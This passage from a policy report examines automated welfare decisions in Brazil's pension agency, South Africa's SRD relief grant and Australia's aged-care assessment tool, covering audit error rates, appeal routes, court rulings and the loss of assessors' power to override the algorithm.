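| Share refused, both routes | 51.6% | 54.5% |
| Appeals per 100 software refusals | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Appeals per 100 staff refusals | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The jump from 41% to 65% does not necessarily mean that the software had become harsher. CGU suggested that the software might have taken over refusals that staff used to make, which would also explain why the staff's rate fell. This can't be the whole explanation, because the combined rate rose too. At the 2021 rate, INSS would have refused about 156,000 fewer claims in 2022. Some of the extra refusals may have been of hopeless claims that counter staff would once have discouraged. CGU thought that losing this early screening might have contributed to the general rise in refusals after INSS moved applications online in 2017.

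The appeal figures are also ambiguous. Appeals against automatic refusals rose from 10,915 to 50,464, mostly because there were more refusals. Claimants appealed slightly less often against automatic refusals than against refusals by staff. This may be because the automatic refusals were more clearly correct, or because claimants found it easier to apply again than to appeal. CGU also counted the appeals in February 2023, when people refused late in 2022 had had little time to lodge one.

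Two of the rules behind the rise were plainly bad. Under one, from August 2022, the software refused maternity pay to anyone who answered "no" when asked whether they had stopped paid work from the start of their leave. Some women may have thought the question meant leaving the job for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, 51,883 of them made by software, and appeals rose from 259 to 5,181. Staff had rarely refused anyone for this reason, since it is hard to prove that a new mother is still working. CGU pointed out the ambiguity in 2023. By 2025 the question had been reworded, but a "no" still led straight to a refusal, and the internal auditors found two women who had answered "no" although the CNIS showed that they had stopped work. One received the benefit after applying again and reaching an official. The other was ineligible for a different reason.

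Under the second rule, the software refused BPC to 120,220 disabled people in 2022 because they appeared to have a current job. The CNIS often contains old jobs with no end date. INSS also counted any paid work, even informal work, that people had declared in the register of low-income families, so someone who declared odd jobs could be refused before anyone considered how much they earned. At the end of December 2022 the government ruled that such a declaration was not enough for a refusal, though the earnings still counted towards the income test. Refusals on this ground fell to 112 in January 2023. CGU expected that many of those already refused would have to rejoin the queue, appeal or go to court.

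Another rule closed BPC claims if the claimant had not supplied requested documents after 35 days, and cancelled any medical or social assessment already booked. CGU thought this conflicted with other INSS rules, which allow 75 days in some cases. INSS replied that the 75 days applied only to claims it treats as withdrawn, and that 35 days gave people five days to see the message and 30 to respond. A disabled person waiting for a hospital report may find 30 days very short, though an official can extend the period if the claimant gives a reason.

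### Comparing software with staff

According to the news agency Folhapress, TCU auditors judged that 10.94% of the refusals made by software between January and May 2024 were wrong, compared with 13.20% of those made by staff in 2023. Aroldo Cedraz, the TCU minister in charge of the case, considered the number of errors above the acceptable limit. The audit left out BPC and disability benefits, which include many of the most complex claims.

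Imenes (2025) added the two rates, 10.94% and 13.20%, and reported that at least 24.14% of claims had been refused. But the rates are shares of two separate groups of refusals, so the combined rate must lie between them.

The software and staff decide different claims, so the software's slightly lower error rate does not show that it is more accurate. Suppose that 5% of staff refusals are wrong in plain cases, such as someone who is years too young for a pension, and 20% are wrong in difficult ones. If 55% of their refusals are in difficult cases, about 13.2% of all their refusals are wrong, which matches the rate TCU found. The table shows what the same staff's error rate would be on the software's refusals, depending on how many of those were difficult cases.

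| Difficult cases among the software's refusals | Staff's error rate on those cases | Software's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 10.94% |
| 40% | 11% | 10.94% |
| 60% | 14% | 10.94% |

The software does much worse than staff in the first row, about the same in the second and better in the third. The first row is closest to what automation is supposed to do, which is decide the simple cases. If the software is mostly deciding simple cases, an error rate near 11% is poor. But the rural claims show that it also refuses difficult cases, and nobody knows how many. A fair test would send the same random sample of claims through both routes and have auditors check the results without knowing which route had decided each claim.

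TCU also found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal in a further 28.64% of the automatic cases. If only a tenth of these refusals were wrong, the software's error rate would be 13.8%, higher than the rate for staff. Together, the errors and inconsistencies affect almost 40% of the sample, close to the 42% (110 of 261) in INSS's internal audit a year later. Because the two sets of auditors worked separately, these similar results are a better reason for concern than the 10.94% error rate alone, but they do not show that staff would have done better. According to TCU's earlier audit of INSS's quality checks, the agency had reported a high proportion of faulty decisions in 2019 and 2020, before automatic refusals became common.

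INSS replied that it applies all the legal criteria to avoid errors and that it had committed to correcting the faults TCU identified. It added that its quality programme, Supertec, had reviewed almost 30,000 cases in a year and upheld the final decision in 91.8% of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict TCU's findings. If half of all decisions are refusals and 12% of those are wrong, wrongful refusals make up 6% of all decisions, and mistaken grants could account for the rest of the 8.2% that Supertec did not uphold. Supertec's results may also be weak evidence about the software, because INSS told CGU in 2023 that it would have to expand the programme before it could check automatic decisions properly.

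The internal audit makes the claim about legal criteria harder to accept. The INSS unit that manages claimants' records responded that the rules for automating rural claims, as the auditors described them, did not comply with the agency's own procedures. The benefits directorate accepted the recommendations.

### Harder claims and the same targets

TCU concluded that automation tends to leave staff with the harder claims, and that INSS should check whether their productivity targets were still realistic. Staff earn more if they meet the targets, and they told the auditors that management valued output much more than the quality of their analysis. In TCU's survey, 73% agreed that the workload left them unable to keep up with changes in the law, which a major reform had rewritten in 2019. In the same survey, 40% said they usually worked beyond their contracted hours to meet the targets. Officials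 who were unsure about a claim often asked colleagues in a WhatsApp group, because official technical advice took too long.

When a target counts claims, a simple pension counts the same as a disputed farming history. Once software removes the simple claims, officials have to meet the target with the rest, and refusing a claim may be quicker than looking for evidence to support it. This may help explain the 13.20% error rate, though TCU did not investigate the causes of the errors. The rate is also an average over every kind of claim staff refused, so it could hide the pattern in the first section's example, in which average errors fall while errors on complex claims rise.

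Automation did not reduce the number of claims staff had to decide. Between 2021 and 2022, the number decided by software almost tripled, but the number decided by staff still rose by 12% because more people were applying. The queue would presumably have been longer without the software, but staff did not end up with spare time.

INSS's automation target has a similar weakness. The agency's only performance indicator was the share of claims that software decided, with no separate figures for grants and refusals. A refusal therefore counted towards the 55% just as a grant did, and so did a second automatic refusal if the person applied again.

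### After a wrong refusal

Claimants whom INSS wrongly refuses can make a new claim after 30 days, ask for a review, appeal to the Social Security Appeals Council, or go to court. Folhapress reports that 27% of the refused claims in TCU's sample later succeeded through review, 37% through a new claim and 13% in court. These shares total 77%, far above the error rate of 11% to 13%, so they probably cover only the refusals that TCU judged to be wrong.

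A new claim is the simplest route, but the same software may decide it. The cassava farmer, for example, might be refused within a few weeks (in the internal audit, one automatic decision took 10 days and another 20). She then waits 30 days and applies again. Unless she has realised that the pending years were the problem, she will probably give the same answers and match the same scenario. She could have a second, identical refusal about two months after her first application.

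Of the 261 people in the internal audit's sample, 78 applied again, including one who made ten claims within six months. Fifteen of the 78 eventually received the benefit. An official decided all fifteen successful claims, which suggests that a new claim helps mainly when it reaches a person. Some of the fifteen first refusals may have been correct, because people may have reached pension age or found new documents in the meantime. The 183 people who did not apply again may have accepted a correct refusal, appealed or given up, but the audit did not follow them further.

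People who appeal need to know why they were refused. CGU examined 65 refusals from January 2023 and found a clear reason in every one, although some notices left out details, such as which supposedly current job had led to a BPC refusal. But two years later, the internal auditors found that 241 of the 261 files lacked at least one of the required records from the benefit system. Some people had to get a court order to make INSS add the missing records.

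Claimants who succeed late can also lose money. If a claimant first provides a necessary document during a review or appeal, INSS pays the benefit only from the day it receives the document, not from the date of the original claim. This rule is reasonable when the claimant ignored an earlier request, but unfair to a farmer if the software never requested the document.

Neither CGU nor the internal auditors measured how long appeals or court cases take. Folhapress notes that going to court can take much longer than dealing with INSS, yet about 16.2% of the benefits granted under the general pension scheme in 2023 came from court decisions. A lawyer quoted by Folhapress, citing INSS data, put the share at 90% for pensions based on dangerous work. Staff are supposed to handle those claims, so INSS's difficulties with them don't come only from software.

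### Pensions that are too low

Someone whose claim succeeds automatically may also lose money. The software counts every period of work, including doubtful ones, when deciding whether to refuse a pension, but only the periods that the register confirms when calculating the amount. It does not prompt the claimant to clear up the rest. In one case INSS's estimate during the application was R$5,776 a month and the pension was R$2,539. The internal auditors found that 29 of the 60 automatically granted pensions they examined were lower than the estimate and 20 were higher. An estimate isn't an entitlement, but in several cases the claimant had unresolved entries in the register that could have raised the pension.

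TCU returned to the subject in a June 2026 ruling, which Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) summarises. TCU found that automation had only partly achieved its aims of shorter queues and faster decisions, and that the share of benefits INSS granted automatically had stayed around its 50% target. Results differed considerably between municipalities and types of benefit, partly because of gaps in the CNIS and partly because claimants' circumstances differ. INSS had also relied on a benefits system from the 1990s. It finished moving to newer software in 2026, too recently for TCU to tell whether decisions had improved.

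TCU concluded that the process put speed ahead of giving people the best benefit they were entitled to. It gave INSS up to 180 days to change the process so that INSS pays the undisputed part of a pension at once and formally tells the claimant which unresolved records might increase it. If that period began on the date of the ruling, it ends in early December 2026.

This is a sensible way to combine automation with a person's chance to correct the data. The claimant has money to live on while looking for an old employment contract, and an official needs to examine only the disputed years. But it helps only people whose undisputed record is already long enough for a pension. INSS has no undisputed amount to pay the farmer with 11 confirmed years and five pending ones. She depends on a separate recommendation from the internal auditors that the software send pending rural years to staff, which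 INSS had 180 days from early 2026 to carry out.

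## South Africa: automated vetting and appeals for a relief grant

Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant have had to appeal without any new evidence. Brazilian claimants can send in a missing document when they appeal, although INSS may then pay only from the day it arrives. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) pays the SRD grant, now R370 a month, to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. Able-bodied people of that age can get no other social assistance. About 8 million people receive the grant, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

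The government created the grant in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and took applications by phone menu, website, WhatsApp and email. By mid-July it had received 7.6 million applications and approved 4.4 million, SAnews reported in *Over four million social relief grant applications approved* (2020). An office-based scheme could hardly have processed applications that fast.

In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law and made applications online-only. It also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court, and the government settled by raising the limit to R624, which was then the official food poverty line. The limit has stayed there, although that line has since risen to R855.

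### From the form to the bank check

The vetting is rules-based. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment on the scheme, set out the regulations behind it. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The applicant fills in the online form, declares that they have insufficient means, and answers questions about how they support themselves.
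2. SASSA compares the applicant's details with government databases, including the population register, tax records, the Unemployment Insurance Fund (UIF) and the student aid scheme, NSFAS. A match may indicate another source of income.
3. SASSA checks with the bank how much money entered the applicant's account that month. If the total is above R624, it refuses the claim.
4. SASSA sends refused applicants an electronic notice with a reason and their right to appeal.

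The regulations list the checks in this order but do not require SASSA to follow it. If a database result conflicts with a bank result, the bank result takes precedence. SASSA repeats the checks every month, so it can approve someone in May and refuse them in June.

Database matches go wrong when the records are out of date. In 2020 SASSA checked applicants against the UIF's records of active contributors as well as people drawing benefits. A shop assistant who had lost a job could fail the check because the contributor list still showed the job.

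### Deposits that are not income

The bank check's figures are accurate but do not show what the money was for. Suppose an unemployed woman does a little gardening and receives three deposits in a month. The last column uses the definition of income that the High Court later adopted.

| Deposit | Counted by the bank check | Counted by the High Court's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for regular gardening | R400 | R400 |
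| Loan from a friend | R200 | R0 |
| Money from a cousin, to buy the cousin a bus ticket | R150 | R0 |
| Total | R750 | R400 |

SASSA would refuse her because R750 is above the limit. If the cousin had handed over the bus fare in cash, the total would have been R600 and she would have passed.

The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) cites sworn statements from people who failed the check because of money they held for relatives, emergency help from family, or child maintenance. The applicants also argued that the check counts transfers within a household twice. For example, if a mother receives R700 and sends R650 of it to her son, both exceed the limit on the same money. People with no income are the most likely to need help from relatives, and the check can count that help as income that disqualifies them.

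Checking income one month at a time disadvantages people with irregular earnings. Someone who earns R900 in one month and nothing in the next two averages R300, well below the limit, but loses the first month's grant. Averaging would fix this but, as in Robodebt, would count earlier wages against people who had since lost their jobs. Counting loans and gifts as earnings is the more serious fault.

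### The High Court case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises grant applicants, sued in July 2023 with supporting statements from 79 people. Judge Leonard Twala ruled on 23 January 2025. He agreed that the state needs safeguards when it hands out public money, but held that they must be reasonable and that the state may not use them to save money by excluding eligible people.

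The government defended online-only applications by arguing that applicants could borrow a smartphone from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, their Chief. Twala replied that many eligible people had no smartphone, computer skills or reliable network, and that people can apply for every other grant in person. He changed the regulation to let people apply at SASSA offices too.

The form asks how applicants get their basic necessities and how much money they received in the last month, including gifts. The organisations wanted the court to strike out both questions. Twala refused, because SASSA may ask about all the money a person receives as long as it ignores whatever is not income or financial support.

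**Income.** Twala defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money that benefits the recipient and that the recipient has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, a person whose brother sent R2,000 every month without a legal duty to do so would apparently still qualify. The National Treasury said that not counting loans and gifts could add up to R60 billion to the grant's annual cost, but Twala held that saving money could not justify excluding people who were entitled to the grant.

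Both sides accepted that the databases used for the automated checks were unreliable. Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to update the government's own records, and found the bank check unfair because it ignored the purpose of each deposit. He declared both checks unconstitutional but did not design a replacement. The Institute has suggested the method SASSA uses for other grants. According to GroundUp's *Can the SRD grant court order be implemented?*, applicants for those grants can state their income in a sworn affidavit, and SASSA can ask for supporting documents.

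Each month SASSA failed to pay 10% to 15% of the applicants it had approved, partly because their bank details were missing or outdated. Twala gave it four months to produce a plan for paying them, and gave the government four months to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

### Appealing on the same data

An applicant has 90 days to appeal online to an Independent Tribunal. The minister appoints its members, whom The Citizen's *Sassa turns down 10 million appeals* describes as professionals from outside both SASSA and the department. The tribunal has another 90 days to confirm or set aside SASSA's decision.

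Appeals rest on very little evidence, however. Under the rules in Acts Online's *Regulations relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress*, an applicant may not submit any evidence that SASSA did not have at the time of the application, and the online application does not accept extra documents. The woman in the example could not explain the bus ticket when she applied, so she could not explain it on appeal either.

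The tribunal reassesses each claim against the information it already has, so under the same rule the result can change only if the data changes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the state's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, described the process similarly at the appeal hearing in 2026. He said that applicants could correct their details on the relevant database and that the tribunal would then verify their eligibility from the database records.

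This might help the shop assistant, if the UIF updates its list in time. It cannot help the woman with the bus ticket, because her bank record contains no mistake. The results fit this explanation:

| Appeals | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Against refusals for having too much money, July to October 2022 | 1.2 to 1.5 million a month | None |
| Against refusals for any reason, July to October 2022 | Not given | 0.5% to 0.83% |
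| All SRD appeals, department's figures from 2024 | About 10 million | About 112,000 in a year |
| All SRD appeals, applicants' lawyer in 2026 | About 1 million a month | About 1% |

The department put its success rate at around 2%, but 112,000 is nearer 1% of 10 million. These are numbers of appeals rather than people, and someone SASSA refuses every month can appeal every month.

Tribunal members could not have examined so many cases properly. Even at one minute each, a million appeals would take about 16,700 hours, or a month's work for roughly 100 full-time staff. The same tribunal had received 2,591 appeals about other grants by the end of September 2022, according to People's Assembly.

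Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two organisations, told the appeal judges that the 99% refusal rate should be "a massive red flag". The rate is strong evidence that appeals correct few errors, but much weaker evidence of how many errors there are, because an appeal process that cannot detect mistakes would refuse claimants equally often whether mistakes were common or rare. For the same reason, the department cannot use the rate to show that its first decisions were right.

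The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow. The Treasury still defended the automated checks, partly by arguing that a wider appeal, which did not yet exist, would correct mistakes. Twala deleted the word "not" from the regulation so that applicants may submit new evidence. He also doubted that a better appeal would be enough, because people who need the money for food would still face a delay.

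Someone would have to read any new evidence. If each appeal took ten minutes, a million a month would occupy about 1,000 full-time staff, though more accurate first decisions should lead to fewer appeals. The tribunal also has power only over SASSA's decision. Even if it accepted a letter proving that the shop assistant's job had ended, the next monthly check could produce the same refusal unless the UIF corrected its list.

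### Fraud, speed and budget

The Treasury argued that no other method proves individual income as reliably as a bank check, and that a scheme of this size invites fraud. In 2020 the Auditor General identified about 30,000 undeserving recipients, fewer than 1% of the 4.4 million people approved by that July, and SASSA then tightened its controls. These recipients already received money from other Covid-19 programmes, so the true number of wrong payments may have been higher. But the department itself told Parliament in June 2022 that "exclusion errors are far larger than inclusion errors", a remark quoted by the Institute for Economic Justice in *IEJ and #PTG file response to government's defence* (2024).

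The argument about speed is stronger. In *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Damons (2026) reports van Eeden's warning that replacing the automated process with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". Spending five minutes a month on each person would take 1.25 million hours a month, the work of nearly 8,000 full-time staff.

SASSA could still automate approvals and use people only for disputes. The Institute's *Submission to DSD on SRD Amendments* (2022) proposed that SASSA accept an affidavit when an applicant disputes tax or UIF data, and suspend applicants who lie. This would need far fewer staff than checking everyone, but some false claims would succeed.

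More accurate vetting would also be expensive. One estimate, discussed below, is that SASSA wrongly refused 4.5 million people. At R370 a month, paying them all would cost about R20 billion a year, nearly 60% of the R33.6 billion budget for 2024/25. Wrongful refusals therefore save the government money and can lower the next budget. The Treasury cut the allocation from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023/24 after approvals fell, and cut it again after SASSA underspent. Twala concluded that the barriers, not a shortage of eligible people, caused the underspending.

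At the appeal hearing, the Treasury estimated that the changes would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. The amount depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it is not an estimate of what accurate vetting would cost.

### How many refusals were wrong

Twala had good grounds to find that eligible people were losing the grant, because the government did not contradict the sworn statements and accepted that the databases were out of date. But he did not need to count the wrongful denials to decide whether the rules were lawful.

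The total number of approvals does not answer the question either.

| | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

When the rules changed in April 2022, the number of people approved almost halved because fewer people applied. The share of applications approved stayed the same. Everyone had to reapply under the new rules, and the Department of Social Development (2022) had expected a temporary fall for that reason. Online-only applications and the lower income limit may also have deterred some people. A year later the number of applications had mostly recovered, but SASSA was refusing a larger share of them, even though the income limit had risen from R350 to R624. This could reflect stricter checks or more ineligible applicants.

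The estimate of 4.5 million wrongful refusals comes from a 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit. Because the unemployment data were one to two years old and people often move in and out of work, SALDRU estimated that SASSA was wrongly refusing about 35% of 13 million eligible people. Nobody had traced the refused applicants to see what they lived on.

The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) uses a sample of about 310 refusals a month from December 2023 to February 2024. SASSA cited another source of income in 71% of refusals, while the Institute's comparison figure for people with "sufficient" means was 24%. If both percentages describe the same people, about two-thirds of the refusals for income were wrong. However, the sample is small and comes from an organisation that was suing the government.

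Following up a random sample of refusals with interviews and documents would give a better answer, though it would still leave out people who never managed to apply online. Twala compared the 18.3 million adults below the poverty line with a budget for 10.5 million, but some of the 18.3 million had never applied, and others may not have met the grant's other conditions.

### The pending appeal

Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because the case was complex and serious. His order is suspended in the meantime (Daily Maverick, 2026), so SASSA has been able to continue the automated checks.

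The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA offices could not help people who cannot afford a phone, and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown. The state's lawyers pointed to call centres, community outreach and self-service kiosks in SASSA offices, though Brickhill said the agency had only piloted the kiosks at some offices.

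On 25 November, the department told MPs that it could not finalise a permanent income support policy until the court gave judgment. The government has extended the grant to March 2028. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to make SASSA extend the same bank and database checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

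## Australian aged care: an algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a long questionnaire linked to an algorithm, has set the funding level for older people in Australia who apply for ongoing care at home. It also sets their priority category, which affects how long they wait. An assessor may spend three hours with an applicant who has complex needs but cannot overrule the algorithm.

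The government made the tool binding on the day it introduced a new Aged Care Act and a new programme, Support at Home, which replaced Home Care Packages. The programme pays for help such as showering, dressing and continence care so that people can stay at home. Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

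These decisions are not fully automated, because a person considers every case, but that person has no discretion over the funding level.

### From interview to funding level

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* describes most of an assessment, and officials explained the rest at a Senate hearing in 2026, which The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports:

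1. The assessor asks for the person's consent and opens a form, which may already contain answers from an earlier screening or assessment.
2. The assessor asks about everyday tasks, such as whether the person can get to places beyond walking distance without help, with some help or not at all.
3. Some answers open further questions or one of 11 validated tools, which are standard clinical tests of matters such as memory and mobility. Assessors without clinical training need a clinical supervisor for some of these.
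4. The assessor lists up to ten health conditions and marks the main one.
5. The assessor confirms on each page that the information is correct and finalises the form. Only then does the algorithm's result appear.
6. The assessor writes a support plan with the person, and an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care, issues the decision.

The algorithm has three layers, according to emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how far existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make someone's care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third.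 These equations give each factor a weight estimated from data.

The ANAO describes the algorithm as rules-based, and the department says it is not artificial intelligence. It applies the same fixed formulas to everyone, but some of the weights were derived from earlier assessments rather than chosen by people, so someone's funding can depend partly on patterns in those assessments.

The Rules define each funding level by the algorithm's criteria, so if the result is level 3 and the assessor thinks the person needs level 4, neither the assessor nor the delegate may approve level 4. At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure the assessor had filled in the tool properly.

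### What the algorithm does not use

Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Atkinson said feeding them in was "not practical". The notes help the assessor write the support plan, so they can influence how a person spends the funding but not the amount.

Motor neurone disease is an example of what can be missed. It gradually paralyses the muscles used to move, speak, swallow and breathe, sometimes within months. An assessor might visit two women on the same day, one who has had arthritis for years and one who learned in the spring that she has motor neurone disease.

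| What the assessor learns | Woman with arthritis | Woman with motor neurone disease | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Needs some help | Needs some help | Answers the algorithm uses |
| Showering | Needs some help | Needs some help | Answers the algorithm uses |
| Main condition | Arthritis | Motor neurone disease | List of health conditions |
| Likely state in six months | Much the same | May be unable to stand or swallow safely | Free-text notes |

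The department says it wants people with similar characteristics and functional needs to receive the same funding. On the day of the visit, the two women have similar abilities, and the urgent difference between them is in the notes. The diagnosis might still count as a compounding factor, but the woman, her family and the assessor could not tell from the published Rules whether it did.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to identify the urgency of such cases. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. The next day the aged care minister, Sam Rae, called the tool a significant improvement on the old system but said he was "not satisfied" with how it set priorities (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026).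 He gave the department three months to review that part.

The pathway should help people with this disease, because officials can write a rule for a diagnosis they know to be urgent. Someone with a fast-growing cancer or a rarer degenerative illness has to wait for officials to notice that they face the same problem. The pathway addresses delays, but people who get through the queue faster can still receive too little funding.

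Assessors may still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative care or the End-of-Life Pathway. The woman with motor neurone disease might qualify for the End-of-Life Pathway later, but her assessor cannot recommend it while she is losing the use of her hands and is not yet dying.

### How assessors lost the override

For years, the design let assessors override the algorithm. The department began work on prototypes in 2020 and ran a small trial with Flinders University in 2022, in which actors played older people and assessors could override the result. In May 2025 the department's guide still told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), and the software had buttons for doing so.

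The Medical Republic reports evidence at the hearing that the decision to stop assessors overriding the algorithm was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If that is right, the guidance contradicted government policy for about a year. Greg Pugh, another senior official, would say only that the decision was "made by government".

Assessors found out late that they could not override the tool. Internal emails show officials settling the wording on override in mid-October 2025. The department planned to send out the new manual on 31 October, the day before the Act took effect, and providers and assessors said they had heard of the change only a few days earlier, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. Managers phoned the assessment organisations with a prepared script stating that assessors must now accept the tool's result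 for ongoing home support, and that this followed "clear legal guidance".

Officials had also prepared answers to likely questions. Their answer to whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate tests. To explain how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer apply their clinical judgement, officials cited the 22,000 assessments behind it and promised regular monitoring.

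The software kept its override button and prompted assessors for a reason whenever they pressed it. From 1 November the department monitored the button's use and raised improper overrides with the assessment organisations through contract management. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an organisation that depends on a government contract has little reason to let its staff make overrides that might be judged improper.

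### What the trials tested

The department's figure of 22,000 comes from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments of real applicants using the questionnaire. The department used the data to build the system of funding levels. According to Liao, officials have acknowledged at Senate hearings that nobody trialled the algorithm itself before its introduction. Both statements can be true, because collecting answers does not test whether a formula turns them into the right amount of care.

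Before the launch, the department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments. Taylor Fry assumed that the department might keep a human decision-maker, and called this an important limitation of its opinion. Its remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace one. It advised running a classification system for a time without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

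The review also found gaps in the data on some conditions that make care complex. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry reasonably thought that most participants probably did not need those tests, but a formula estimated from few examples of a problem will be less reliable for people who have it, especially in combination with others. Few assessors used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

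Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* also objects that each of the 11 validated tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each tool were right 95% of the time (a hypothetical figure) and a person were assessed with all 11, all of them would be right only 57% of the time. This overstates the problem, because most people are not assessed with all 11 and a small error in one may not change the funding level. The article's stronger point is that no study has compared the overall tool's results with the services people went on to need.

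A direct test would have independent clinicians assess a sample of the same people and compare their conclusions with the algorithm's. Pocock told officials in June 2026 that they had not run such a test. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that an outside organisation had examined the data, but no provider, advocacy group or expert had audited the results.

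### The argument from consistency

The department's main defence is that the old system was unfair. Pugh told the senators that people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the Home Care Packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but in some parts of the country the share was as high as 60%. Differences in health might explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Assessors' discretion under the old system seems to have worked rather like discretion in the Dutch grants office, where the result depended on which official handled the case.

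Pugh also argued that some people had received more than they needed, citing A$4 billion of unspent money in the old programme. This evidence is weaker, since people may also leave money unspent because they cannot find a care worker. But funds are limited, so if assessors place too many people at the top level, others wait longer for any care.

These are good arguments for a standard questionnaire and formula, but they are less convincing against allowing any overrides, because the department could already supervise them. The software recorded a reason for each override, and officials could monitor which organisations used it. They could have investigated an organisation that raised one in three applicants to a higher level, while leaving alone one that raised one in 50.

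Rae has denied that the change was meant to save money and says that spending on aged care has risen by more than 40% since his party took office. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, argues in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, that many of the programme's features ration access and limit spending, even where they have other legitimate aims. This resembles Lipsky's account of rationing, except that the rationing now comes from the programme's settings rather than the habits of overworked staff. She adds that such savings may be illusory, because a year of residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person, compared with about A$30,000 for support at home.

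### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with the result has 28 days from receiving the decision notice to ask the department for an internal review. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, against 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly average rose about tenfold, from 14 to 141. Some of the increase may be due to publicity, or to other features of the new programme that people disliked. Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the total had passed 1,000 by July.

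By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. The outcomes that Liao lists account for 541 of them.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| No outcome given | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers affirmed or changed the decision in 224 cases, and changed it in 132 of them, or 59%. This does not show that the tool is wrong more often than it is right, mainly because the people who ask for a review are those who think their result is too low. If the tool classified 1,000 people and got 50 of them wrong, its error rate would be 5%. If 20 of those 50 asked for a review, along with 10 people whose results were correct, reviewers who made no mistakes would change 20 of the 30 decisions, or 67%.

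Dividing the 132 changes by the total number of assessments would be just as misleading, because it would understate how often results are wrong. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, or about 117,000 in seven months at that pace, so the 132 would amount to roughly one in 900. Many people with a wrong result never ask for a review, perhaps because they are ill, do not know what level they should have received, or are relieved to get anything. Those who received too much have no reason to ask for one.

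Some decisions may also have been changed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. For example, a reviewer might find that the assessor recorded "some help" with showering for a man who cannot shower at all. With the corrected answer, the formula would give a higher level, but it would have worked as designed both times. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules as delegates. If so, they would have to affirm a result that followed correctly from accurate answers even if it left the person without enough care, and the 92 affirmed decisions could include cases in which the algorithm itself was at fault.

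The 215 withdrawals are equally hard to interpret. Some people may have accepted an explanation or obtained a fresh assessment, while others may have given up, gone into residential care or died. The department would need to follow up these cases to find out.

By the Senate hearing a few months earlier, the department had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181, changing the decision in 24 (13%). Of the 425 it finalised between then and June, it changed 108 (25%). One likely reason for the increase is that invalid requests are quick to close, so the difficult cases are finalised later. Officials at the hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged a result, which would have been a second measure of disagreement.

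Whatever the true error rate, older people have to find the mistakes themselves. The Inspector-General objects in general to making people complain after the harm has happened, because this falls hardest on those who are vulnerable, traumatised or unable to manage a formal process. Some clients need the review because the tool has underestimated their dementia, and dementia also makes a 28-day deadline easy to miss.

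### What the Ombudsman found

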